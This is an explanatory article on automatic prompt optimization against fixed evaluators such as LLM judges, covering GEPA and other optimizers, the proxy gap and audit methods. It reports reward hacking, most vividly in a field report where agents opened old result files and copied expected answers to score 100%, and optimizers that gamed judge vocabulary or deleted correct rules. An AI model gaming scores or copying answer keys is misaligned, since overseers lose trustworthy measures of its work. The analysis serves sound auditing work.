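# Optimizing Prompts Against a Fixed Evaluator: Why Small Edits Have Effects That Are Hard to Predict, and How to Audit Them

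## Background: prompts, evaluators and scores

Prompt optimization is the automatic rewriting of a large language model's instructions, using a score to choose between versions. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it is given. Companies adapt these models to particular jobs largely by writing instructions in ordinary language. People used to revise those instructions by hand, but a program called a prompt optimizer can now do it. The optimizer proposes new versions (candidate prompts), runs the model with each one on a set of test cases, collects the scores and keeps the candidate that scores best. The evaluator is whatever turns the model's outputs into a score. It may be a set of tests, a formula, a second language model (an LLM judge) or a mixture of these.

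As an example, a fictional company has an assistant that reads contract clauses one at a time, explains how each compares with the company's purchasing policy, and then judges it acceptable or not. The test cases are 100 past clauses, each with the explanation that a company lawyer wrote at the time. An LLM judge compares the assistant's explanation with the lawyer's and passes or fails the answer. Under the original instructions, the judge passes 62 of the 100 answers. Two lawyers who read the same answers without seeing the judge's results find 65 of them sound.

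The optimizer then tries adding a sentence that tells the assistant to begin every explanation by naming the policy section from which the clause deviates. The judge now passes 84 answers, up from 62, because it gives too much weight to policy vocabulary. The lawyers find only 58 answers sound. An explanation that begins by naming a deviation tends to go on to describe one, so the assistant has begun to reject harmless clauses. The optimizer keeps the sentence because the judge's count rose and it doesn't receive the lawyers' count.

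The judge's pass rate is the proxy score, the number the optimizer tries to raise. Task quality is how well the assistant does what the company wants, and the lawyers' count is an estimate of it. The needless rejections are an example of off-target behaviour, which the proxy score does not measure but an edit can still change.

Real systems score contract review in much the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on prompt optimization in production, describes compliance tests in which each record holds a clause, a human reviewer's decision on whether it is a violation, the passage the reviewer flagged and their written reason. The evaluator checks the assistant's decision against the reviewer's, passes the assistant's flagged passage if the tokens it shares with the reviewer's make up at least half of all the tokens in the two combined, and uses an LLM judge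 to decide whether the two reasons mean the same thing. Two other suites, which have free-form output, use only an LLM judge. Wahi's suites held between 9 and 100 cases, so one case was worth between 1 and 11 percentage points.

### How the output depends on the text before it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers set the weights during training, and ordinary use does not change them. Someone who cannot retrain a model can still change its behaviour by changing the text it is given.

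Users write only part of that text. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (Choi, Baek and Hwang, 2025) divides the input into a system prompt that sets general behaviour, a user prompt that describes a task, and the query to answer. The system prompt comes first, and the company that runs the product usually writes it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the system prompt for its Claude apps appears at the start of every conversation, supplies facts such as the names of current products, encourages certain behaviours, and changes from time to time.

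This text can influence outputs very directly. In September 2026 Anthropic added an example to one model's system prompt in which a parent asks for a fast blue hedgehog on a birthday banner, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) entered the parent's request and got the example's answer almost word for word, including the axolotl. His request was identical to the one in the example, which is the most favourable case for copying. He left open whether the same lines also make axolotls more likely in unrelated conversations, which is harder to tell from reading the prompt.

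A persistent instruction is any text that a system reuses across many inputs. Persistent instructions include system prompts, sets of worked examples, instruction files in software projects, and the notes that an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) saves for later use.

### Why a persistent change reaches further

Models also revise their work within a single conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model edit an essay repeatedly while a second model rated each draft and gave feedback. The ratings improved, but quality as judged by human readers stayed the same or fell. This failure resembles the one at the fictional company, but the damage is limited to one bad essay because the next conversation starts afresh.

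An instruction added to a shared prompt precedes every later input, including inputs nobody had in mind when accepting it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper with no new experiments on language models, argues that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers, while a misleading explanation in a refinement loop may spoil one. A stored prompt is also easier to repair, because its owner can compare versions and restore an earlier one.

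Choi and colleagues optimized a single system prompt on one group of tasks, then tested it on 14 tasks not used in the optimization, with ten different user prompts for each. The average score rose from 32.2 under a default system prompt to 41.4, and 12 of the 14 tasks improved. The two tasks in the group they label "grounding" got worse, falling from 15.1 to 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7, which the average alone would not show.

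### The policy, the two expected scores and the gap

A little notation keeps these things apart. Let x be an input, such as a contract clause, and y an output. Write q₀ for the model with its weights fixed, and p for the persistent text. Wahi defines the prompt-conditioned policy as

πₚ(y | x) = q₀(y | p, x),

which is the probability that the system produces y when it receives x under prompt p. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Editing the prompt replaces πₚ with another policy although q₀ is the same. The policy under the starting prompt p₀ is π₀.

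Now let R(x, y) be the true worth of an output for the task and R̂(x, y) the evaluator's score for it. Averaging over the inputs the system will meet and the outputs it will give yields two expected values:

J(πₚ) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(πₚ) = E[R̂(x, y)].

J is the expected task quality and Ĵ the expected proxy score. A prompt optimizer searches for the p with the highest Ĵ, estimated on its test cases. When both quantities are on the same scale, their difference is the proxy gap:

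g(πₚ) = Ĵ(πₚ) − J(πₚ).

At the fictional company, the estimated gap was 0.62 − 0.65 = −0.03 before the edit and 0.84 − 0.58 = 0.26 after it. The judge's scores went from slightly too low to far too high, though nobody had changed the judge. The change in the gap, 0.29, measures the edit's effect separately from the initial error.

The gap g is easy to misread. If a judge scores every output 0.1 too high, g is 0.1 for every prompt, but the judge still ranks the prompts correctly and a search against it does no harm. A gap of −0.03 could come from an accurate judge, but it could also come from one that wrongly failed 20 sound answers and wrongly passed 17 unsound ones. An optimizer could then raise the score by producing more of the unsound answers that the judge passes, without fixing the wrongful failures. Wahi therefore advises reporting J and Ĵ separately alongside the gap, and warns against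 comparing gaps between benchmarks with unmatched scales.

J is an idealization that cannot be measured directly, and the evidence for it can have errors of its own. In the code-quality benchmark of Wahi's field report, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model tuned to agree with them labelled the other 39. New test cases alone do not solve this problem. A held-out set consists of cases whose contents and failures the optimizer never sees. It shows whether a prompt overfits the old cases, but if the same judge scores the new ones, it will make the same mistakes on them. The lawyers were useful because they did not favor policy vocabulary as the judge did.

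Reward hacking is raising the proxy score by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. The clearest sign is a step at which Ĵ rises and J falls, although an exploit can also leave J unchanged. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) first defined the idea formally. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that when all stochastic policies (those that may choose among actions at random) are available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. A prompt of limited length reaches only some of those policies, so the theorem does not establish that any given search will do harm, but it is unwise to rely on a proxy being safe to optimize without limit.

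Evaluators have exploitable errors because they reduce a complex aim to a simple signal. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as lossy compression, in which different behaviours receive the same score. Tests cover only some requirements, and a judge has limited capacity and sees limited context. Wahi adds that a single number can still order outputs perfectly well for a particular task. Problems arise when the score misses or misvalues something and the search can reach behaviour that benefits from the error.

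### One selection, a fixed evaluator and a repaired one

How an evaluator's error plays out depends on what happens between one scoring and the next.

In the simplest arrangement, best-of-n selection, the assistant writes, say, eight explanations of a clause, the judge scores them, and the user receives the best-scoring one. Even the first selection can favour the judge's mistakes, since the judge may score an explanation stuffed with the right vocabulary above a sounder one. But the prompt stays the same, so the judge's scores don't affect the assistant's next eight explanations.

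With a fixed evaluator, the optimizer revises the prompt many times against the same judge. Each accepted edit adds some information about what the judge scores highly, and over many rounds the prompt can accumulate a good deal of it. The fictional company optimized its prompt this way.

If the company's engineers noticed the problem, rewrote the judge's instructions and resumed the optimization, the judge and the prompt would be adapting to each other, which Wahi calls evaluator–policy co-adaptation. The new instructions may close one loophole and open another. They also change what a score means, so a drop from 84 under the old judge to 80 under the new one doesn't show that the prompt got worse.

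*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator, and the aggressiveness of the search as a separate quantity. On that view, two teams using the same judge can get very different results because one searched harder.

### Weights, selection and text

Editing a prompt is one of three places where optimization can act on a language model system. The table condenses Wahi's comparison.

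| Where optimization acts | What changes | What persists | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's parameters | A new version of the model | The parameters, which are hard to interpret |
| Selection among outputs | Which sampled output the user receives | The scorer and the selection rule | The sampled outputs and the choice among them |
| Persistent text | Instructions, examples or saved notes | A text with a version history | Every word added, removed or revised |

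Changing a prompt can be quicker than replacing a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the effect quickly. The return to the previous model began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

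Wahi declines to rank prompt optimization, output selection and training by safety, because a short prompt can state an exploit outright that a training run never finds. Systems also combine these methods. A prompt may make a bad behaviour more common, selection may then favour outputs that show it, and later training on those outputs may fix it in the weights.

The last column of the table also needs qualification. *PromptCOS* (2025), a study of copyright auditing for system prompts, reports that optimization often yields prompts that people cannot read. Even a prompt in plain English can be read only by people who have access to it. Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search off, but does not publish the others. When Willison asked a Claude model about a tool for ending abusive conversations, the model described rules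 that are not in the published text and attributed them to further blocks that the product adds. The owner of a system can usually read the whole prompt.

### What reading leaves open

A prompt edit can surprise even an owner who has the full text. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic's staff made the change without an optimizer, and the line appeared to concern only length. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had shown no regressions, and the company felt confident releasing the line. Complaints about the product led to a wider investigation, in which engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to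 measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest, and in hindsight it has a plausible explanation, since Anthropic also says the newer model's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. But that explanation was no easier to see in the two sentences themselves. In the notation above, a reviewer reads the prompt p, but the behaviour is πₚ, which depends just as much on the model q₀. Nobody can read q₀'s weights the way they read a prompt, and the behaviour can be observed only on inputs that may not have arrived yet.

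A reviewer can read an optimized prompt in full and still not know what the model will do. According to Wahi's field report, "no reading of a patch establishes how it will behave". Reading can still catch a test case copied into the prompt, an instruction to open outside files or a change to the required output format.

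## How an optimizer rewrites a prompt

Most prompt optimizers use a language model to write new prompts. One example is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). Many later studies compare their methods with it. GEPA works on systems that have one or more prompts and fixed weights. It takes a starting prompt, training cases, an evaluator and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one case, including the scoring.

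### One cycle of GEPA

GEPA first splits the training cases into two groups. It looks for faults on the feedback cases and compares candidates on the selection cases. If the fictional company gave it the 100 past clauses, 50 might go into each group. GEPA would score the starting prompt on the 50 selection cases and then repeat this cycle:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool of candidates. At first the pool holds only the starting prompt.
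2. It draws a small batch of feedback cases. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which ran GEPA on systems of several agents, used batches of three.
3. It runs the assistant on the batch and records a trace of each run, which includes the input, the reasoning, any use of tools and the answer.
4. The evaluator scores each answer and, where it can, adds feedback in words. This might be an error message from a compiler, a list of unmet requirements or a comment by a human grader.
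5. A language model reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback. It diagnoses which parts of the prompt led to the failures and writes a revision.
6. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score hasn't risen, it discards the revision. Otherwise it adds the revision to the pool and scores it on all the selection cases.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection cases. If the system has several prompts, each cycle revises one of them, in rotation.

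The revised prompt can be far longer than the original. For one step of a question-answering system, Agrawal and colleagues started with a one-sentence instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA expanded this into a prompt with sections on purpose, lessons and strategy. The new prompt tells the model to look for linked documents that the first search missed, and gives the population of the Madeira archipelago as an example.

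The evaluator's tendencies can enter the prompt at step 5. Suppose the company's judge fails an explanation and comments that it doesn't name the relevant policy section. A model given this comment will reasonably propose an instruction to name the section. Step 6 is then a low bar, because with pass-or-fail scores the revision needs only one extra pass in a batch of three. The 50 selection cases are a stricter test, but the same judge scores them.

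### Keeping more than one candidate

An optimizer could simply revise its best-scoring prompt every time. Agrawal and colleagues found that such a search tends to hit on one good strategy and then spend the rest of its budget on failed refinements of it. GEPA instead keeps a Pareto set. A prompt belongs to the set if it achieves the best score on at least one selection case and no other prompt dominates it, meaning that no other prompt does at least as well on every case and better on some. Here are invented scores for three prompts on four cases:

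| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.600 |

A and C tie for the best score on case 1, A is best on cases 2 and 3, and B is best on case 4. GEPA drops C because A matches it on case 1 and beats it on the rest. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random, in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best, so A has a 75% chance and B a 25% chance. A rule that selected the two prompts with the highest averages would have kept A and C and dropped B, the only prompt that does well on case 4. If the search ended here, GEPA would return A.

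On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this way of choosing raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always revising the best prompt and 5.11 for keeping the top four. However, B stays in the set because of a single score, so if the judge gave that score by mistake, GEPA may keep revising a prompt that has no real advantage.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

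Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's weights. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer that searches over instructions and worked examples together. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

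| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (instructions a program can check) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
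| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, though by less than a point on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025. GEPA used most of its rollouts to compare candidates on the selection cases, and needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on the feedback cases to reach its best prompts. On GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights outsiders cannot train, GEPA raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, and MIPROv2 raised it to 58.67.

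GEPA edits text using written feedback, while GRPO edits weights using only a number for each answer. Wahi notes that GEPA's success with few rollouts may reflect the richer feedback, so the comparison doesn't establish that optimizing text is better than optimizing weights.

The gains over the starting prompt have some independent support. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, ran both prompt optimizers on the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. MIPROv2 raised the average score from 50.20 to 56.85, and GEPA raised it to 61.14, similar to the original gains. Scores on individual tasks agree less between the two studies. On AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, the starting prompt scored 27.33 in one study and 47.33 in the other, and MIPROv2 lowered the first score but raised the second.

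GEPA has an optional merge step, which builds a candidate from prompts that developed separately. Merging raised the average on GPT-4.1 mini a little further, to 66.36. But good prompts for separate parts of a system don't always work well together. On IFBench with Qwen3 8B, merging lowered the score to 28.23, well below the starting prompt's, and Chen saw a similar fall.

The cycle raises whatever score it is given. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by inverting the score so that the search favoured prompts that made the model fail. Each prompt still had to describe the task correctly. The resulting prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an otherwise ordinary instruction, and it lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a final answer.

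### What the optimizer sees of the evaluator

Optimizers differ in how much information they get about the evaluator, and this affects which of its errors they can exploit. OPRO, an early method, gets very little. It gives a language model earlier prompts with their scores and instructs it to write a better one. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) describes this approach as black-box optimization over prompt strings. At the fictional company, OPRO could find that an instruction to name policy sections raises the score, but only after some candidate happened to include it, and without any information about why the score rose.

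Scores also guide MIPROv2's search. According to *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), it uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next combination of instructions and worked examples to try based on the results so far. The examples go into the prompt whole. If one of them is an unsound contract review that the judge scores highly, the assistant can copy the fault even though no instruction mentions it. Someone reviewing the prompt would have to check the examples as carefully as the instructions.

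ProTeGi and TextGrad rely on written critiques. ProTeGi gives a language model a batch of errors and asks what was wrong with the prompt, then rewrites the prompt accordingly and keeps several of the best versions. TextGrad applies the idea to multi-step systems by passing critiques backwards, first asking how the answer should change and then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. If the feedback consists only of the question, the assistant's answer and the correct answer, the optimizer learns the labels and any errors in them. If an LLM judge writes the feedback, the optimizer also gets the judge's reasons and can copy their wording into the prompt.

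GEPA can receive all of this together with the traces, and the choice of feedback matters a good deal. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes a version that selects feedback adaptively. It used half the rollouts and found prompts that beat those of standard GEPA by 7.69 points on new dialogues about familiar services and by 5.19 points on dialogues about unfamiliar ones. Detailed feedback makes the search more efficient, but it also reveals more of the judge's preferences to the optimizer. Withholding the judge's comments would only partly hide those preferences, because the scores still reveal some of them.

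### Whether critiques find the cause of a failure

ProTeGi and TextGrad treat a critique as a "textual gradient". In ordinary training, a gradient gives which way to change each weight to reduce the error, so it depends directly on the correct answers. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if critiques worked the same way, wrong answers in the training data should lead to worse prompts.

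The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with made-up operators. Some runs replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones. Test accuracy did not drop significantly when there was no validation step or when the validation answers were correct. The comparisons without validation had 30 runs per setting and a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. Those with validation had only five runs and a 12% chance, so they are weak evidence. Leaving the training answers out altogether did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles when there was no validation step.

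Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that critiques usually lead to general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely draw a lesson from a particular question. The reason an optimizer gives for an edit may therefore have little to do with why the edit worked.

One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for the logic puzzles told the model that these puzzles always have definite answers and that it should never accept "unknown" prematurely. The first claim is false, because in some puzzles nobody can tell whether a particular character is lying. They traced the instruction to a critique from a language model that had got such a puzzle wrong. The instruction still raised accuracy, because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer. When the optimizer had the correct answers, it typically produced softer advice to try several approaches first,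 which was truer but worked less well. An owner who looked only at accuracy would prefer the false instruction, although it discourages the right answer in puzzles that have no definite answer.

An optimizer can also misdiagnose failures from the start. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%, even though GEPA only accepts a revision that scores higher on its batch. They propose keeping the hypothesis about a failure separate from the rewriting and giving each hypothesis a label, so that a person can see what the optimizer was trying to fix.

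A model instructed to find failures may invent some when there are none. In an informal experiment in *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'*, lydianottingham had GPT-4o mini analyse a system prompt under which Claude Opus 4.5 already answered every question correctly. GPT-4o mini described the prompt as vague and wrote longer and longer versions, all of which scored 100%.

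### When the search helps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, compared six optimizers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each optimizer three times on each task. The six included OPRO but not GEPA, TextGrad or MIPROv2. Each optimizer had 20 training questions and tried about 100 candidate prompts. In 49% of the 72 runs, the final prompt did worse on the test questions than the unoptimized baseline.

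The results varied greatly by task. On HelpSteer2, the model must rate answers against a rubric and reply in JSON, a structured data format. All six methods raised the average score from 68.0, the best of them to 74.8. The model could produce JSON but wrote ordinary prose unless told otherwise. On the three tasks that accept free-form text, the best method gained 0.6 to 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimization helps when the score rewards something the model can do but doesn't do by default.

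In other cases, searching for a better prompt may improve scores very little. A separate experiment tested all 100 combinations of ten prompts for each of two agents working in sequence. The choice of prompt for either agent explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, while the difficulty of the question explained between 19% and 91%.

A score gain that comes from formatting may be weak evidence of improvement in the underlying skill. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026), one GEPA run raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to output only the boxed answer and to write exact values instead of decimals. Some of the gain came from these instructions, which turned answers that the evaluator had previously rejected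 for their form into matches. The change helps an owner who needs this format, but the gain overstates any improvement in mathematics.

The effect of optimization also depends on the model. With Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved scores on HelpSteer2, while four improved scores on Feedback-Bench, where only one had helped Haiku. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise testing again after every model update. A prompt optimized for one model can still help another. When Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, the average score rose by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 points for prompts that GEPA had written for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

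A long search sometimes finds no improvement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to use GEPA to make Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions as often as human respondents do. After about 8,000 evaluations, with 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 validation prompts, GEPA had found no instruction better than the original. With little data, writing a prompt carefully may work better than optimizing it. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimizer it tested that works by reflecting on failures.

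Chen asked how much of an optimizer's benefit comes from its elaborate parts. The control method gives a language model randomly chosen training examples, has it write a prompt, and keeps the prompt if it beats the best one so far on validation cases. It doesn't use information about failures. On GPT-4.1 mini, it matched GEPA's average of 61.14 with 1,761 rollouts per task instead of 3,936. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, the two tied on AIME-2025, and the control led on the other tasks. These were single runs with unequal budgets, so they don't establish which method is better, but they show that much of an optimizer's gain can come from writing many candidates and choosing among them.

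Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, kept the feedback but dropped the pool of candidates. A "teacher" model repeatedly revises a single prompt after reading feedback from its rollouts. They report that this method matches or beats GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage is larger with stronger teachers. The Pareto set may therefore have looked so valuable in the earlier comparison because a small model, Qwen3 8B, wrote the revisions. Chang and Chen call their results preliminary, and GRPO did better than their method on some interactive games.

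Before paying for a full search, Zhang and colleagues recommend writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts and testing them on 20 held-out questions. They suggest optimizing only if the best candidate beats the baseline by more than 2 points. The check takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. It correctly distinguished HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but they derived the rule from those same tasks. The threshold also suits graded scores better than pass-or-fail ones. With pass-or-fail scoring, one question out of 20 is worth 5 points, and the best of 20 candidates could easily gain that much by luck.

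### Notes that an agent rewrites for itself

A model can revise an agent's saved notes much as it revises a system prompt. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* extends GEPA's cycle to worked examples, tool descriptions and skills, which are saved instructions for a recurring kind of work. After reading failed runs, the reflecting model might propose a new skill for reproducing test failures instead of rewording a sentence. Another method, SkillOpt, edits a saved skill file. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning*, SkillOpt scored 4.16 points lower than GEPA on MATH-500, though this was an exploratory comparison of one run of each.

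When a model rewrites a whole file of notes at every step, it may compress long, detailed notes into a much shorter summary and perform worse because the detail is gone. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls this context collapse and recommends adding and amending separate entries instead. GEPA would test such a rewrite on a batch of cases before accepting it, but an agent that overwrites its own notes as it works may have no such test and no earlier version to restore.

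## How optimized prompts exploit errors in the score

An optimized prompt comes to exploit an evaluator's mistakes mainly when those mistakes follow a pattern. If the fictional company's judge gave the wrong verdict at random on one answer in ten, a candidate prompt might score too high by luck and the optimizer might keep it, but no wording could make the lucky errors happen again. The judge's preference for policy vocabulary, by contrast, affects nearly every clause. Any candidate that produces more of this vocabulary gains a few passes, and the optimizer keeps the sentence that produced it.

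### Wahi's field report

The most detailed account of optimized prompts exploiting scoring errors is the field report by Wahi, an engineer who ran optimization loops in production for several months in 2026. The loops used ten suites of test cases, nine of legal and commercial documents and one of software code. There were about fifty iterations in all, usually about five per run. Most runs rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviewed documents. A separate loop rewrote the instructions of an LLM judge to bring its ratings of code closer to a set of reference ratings. The report describes eleven kinds of failure, which arose in the judges, the scoring software, the labels and the optimizers' responses to them.

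The evidence has serious limits. Each pass rate comes from a single run. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case, but Wahi did not study the variance properly. Every agent and judge belonged to one proprietary model family, so some of the errors may be peculiar to that family. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, because the systems are internal and the code and data are not public. The cases are most useful as evidence of how such failures unfold. They can't be used to estimate how common the failures are, because Wahi wrote down whatever turned up during other work. One optimization run on the largest suite, which has 100 cases, had no incidents.

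### Stock vocabulary

In the compliance suites, the LLM judge was supposed to pass an agent's explanation if it meant the same as the human reviewer's, but it often graded the wording instead. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both flagged a revenue target that didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent's explanation was that the contractor had no control over the revenue, and the reviewer's was that this was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

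An optimizer using this judge's scores then rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision, the share of its reported defects that are real, did not change. According to Wahi, the history of earlier edits gave the optimizer no indication that the judge was sensitive to keywords. The search found this weakness because copying the judge's vocabulary was an easier way to raise the score than finding defects more accurately.

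The rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is hard to interpret. The judge had been failing some sound explanations, so 23.1% was probably too low, and part of the rise may have corrected that. Unchanged precision shows that the agent got no better at finding defects, but it doesn't show how many of the newly passed explanations were unsound. The number of cases is also unclear. The compliance suites had at most 19 cases each, and in a suite of that size, 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13, while 80.0% must mean 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Unless the figures combine several suites, the judge scored different numbers of explanations before and after the edit.

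### A corrupted label

A data pipeline turned the reviewers' feedback into labels for the test cases. If a record lacked a particular string, the pipeline labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. For example, it labelled one agreement compliant although the agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires.

The agent correctly flagged the missing tax clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm because it didn't match the label. To stop the agent from flagging missing tax clauses, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from its prompt. The score went up, but the agent got worse at its job. Wahi doesn't report how much the score rose or how many later reviews the deletion would have affected.

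A better judge would have made no difference here, because it would have applied the same wrong label. The case seems to conflict with the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, in which wrong training answers usually did little damage because critiques tended to produce general advice. This wrong label probably did more damage because it contradicted a specific rule already in the prompt, which made that rule the obvious thing to delete.

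The labels in this case were wrong by accident, but someone who deliberately tampers with the feedback can also steer an optimizer towards harmful prompts, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025).

### A rubric replaced by a placeholder

The code-quality judge rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. An early version of the loop that tuned the judge tried to reduce the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings.

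The model that rewrote the judge's instructions replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose that contained none of the expected rating fields. The software that read the ratings could not parse this text and entered a 3 for every quality without warning. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the prompt with no rubric as the best candidate.

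A constant can win in this way because the error measure is the average distance between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Suppose four pieces of code have human ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 2, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.25. A constant 3 is off by 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. The constant gives no information about which code is better, but it is closer to the typical human rating. Measuring whether the judge ranks good code above bad code would have exposed the problem.

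The report's text says that only a human audit caught the faulty prompt, but its table of automatic rejections lists the same incident. Software errors could also penalize good prompts. One edit changed the requested output from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The agent complied and classified the cases correctly, but the scoring script couldn't read a list and crashed. Depending on the setup, the crash either stopped the run or gave the prompt a score of zero.

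### Cached answers

In some early runs, the agents could read files, and previous evaluations had left their result files in the same workspace. An agent that found a task ambiguous would list the directory, open the old results and copy the expected answer for the current case. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%. After Wahi deleted the old files and took away the agents' tools, the same instructions scored 68.1%, or 32 out of 47. Across the six suites that showed this pattern, the runs with access to old results all scored 100%, and the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

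A faulty test case revealed the leak. Its reference answer counted the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would reach that answer, yet the agents passed the case. Wahi later added such faulty cases on purpose.

The clean scores may slightly understate what the agents could do. Some prompts told the agent to read a reference file, and without the tools, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to read it. These timeouts could explain part of a difference in scores, but not how an agent passed the impossible case.

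Any prompt, including the original, could have scored 100% in that workspace, so no prompt edit caused this failure. When every candidate scores 100%, a search can't use the score to choose between them. In the framework paper, Wahi therefore treats access to an answer key as a change to the environment, which a study should report separately from changes to the text. An edit can still lead an agent to an answer key by telling it to look for files, and automatic checks rejected three edits with such instructions.

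The stock preamble, the deleted tax rules and the missing rubric all came from edits, but only the preamble exploited an LLM judge's bias. The tax rules were deleted because of a wrong label, and the missing rubric won because of a parser's default value. An owner who examines only the judge would miss these last two errors.

### Evidence from other systems

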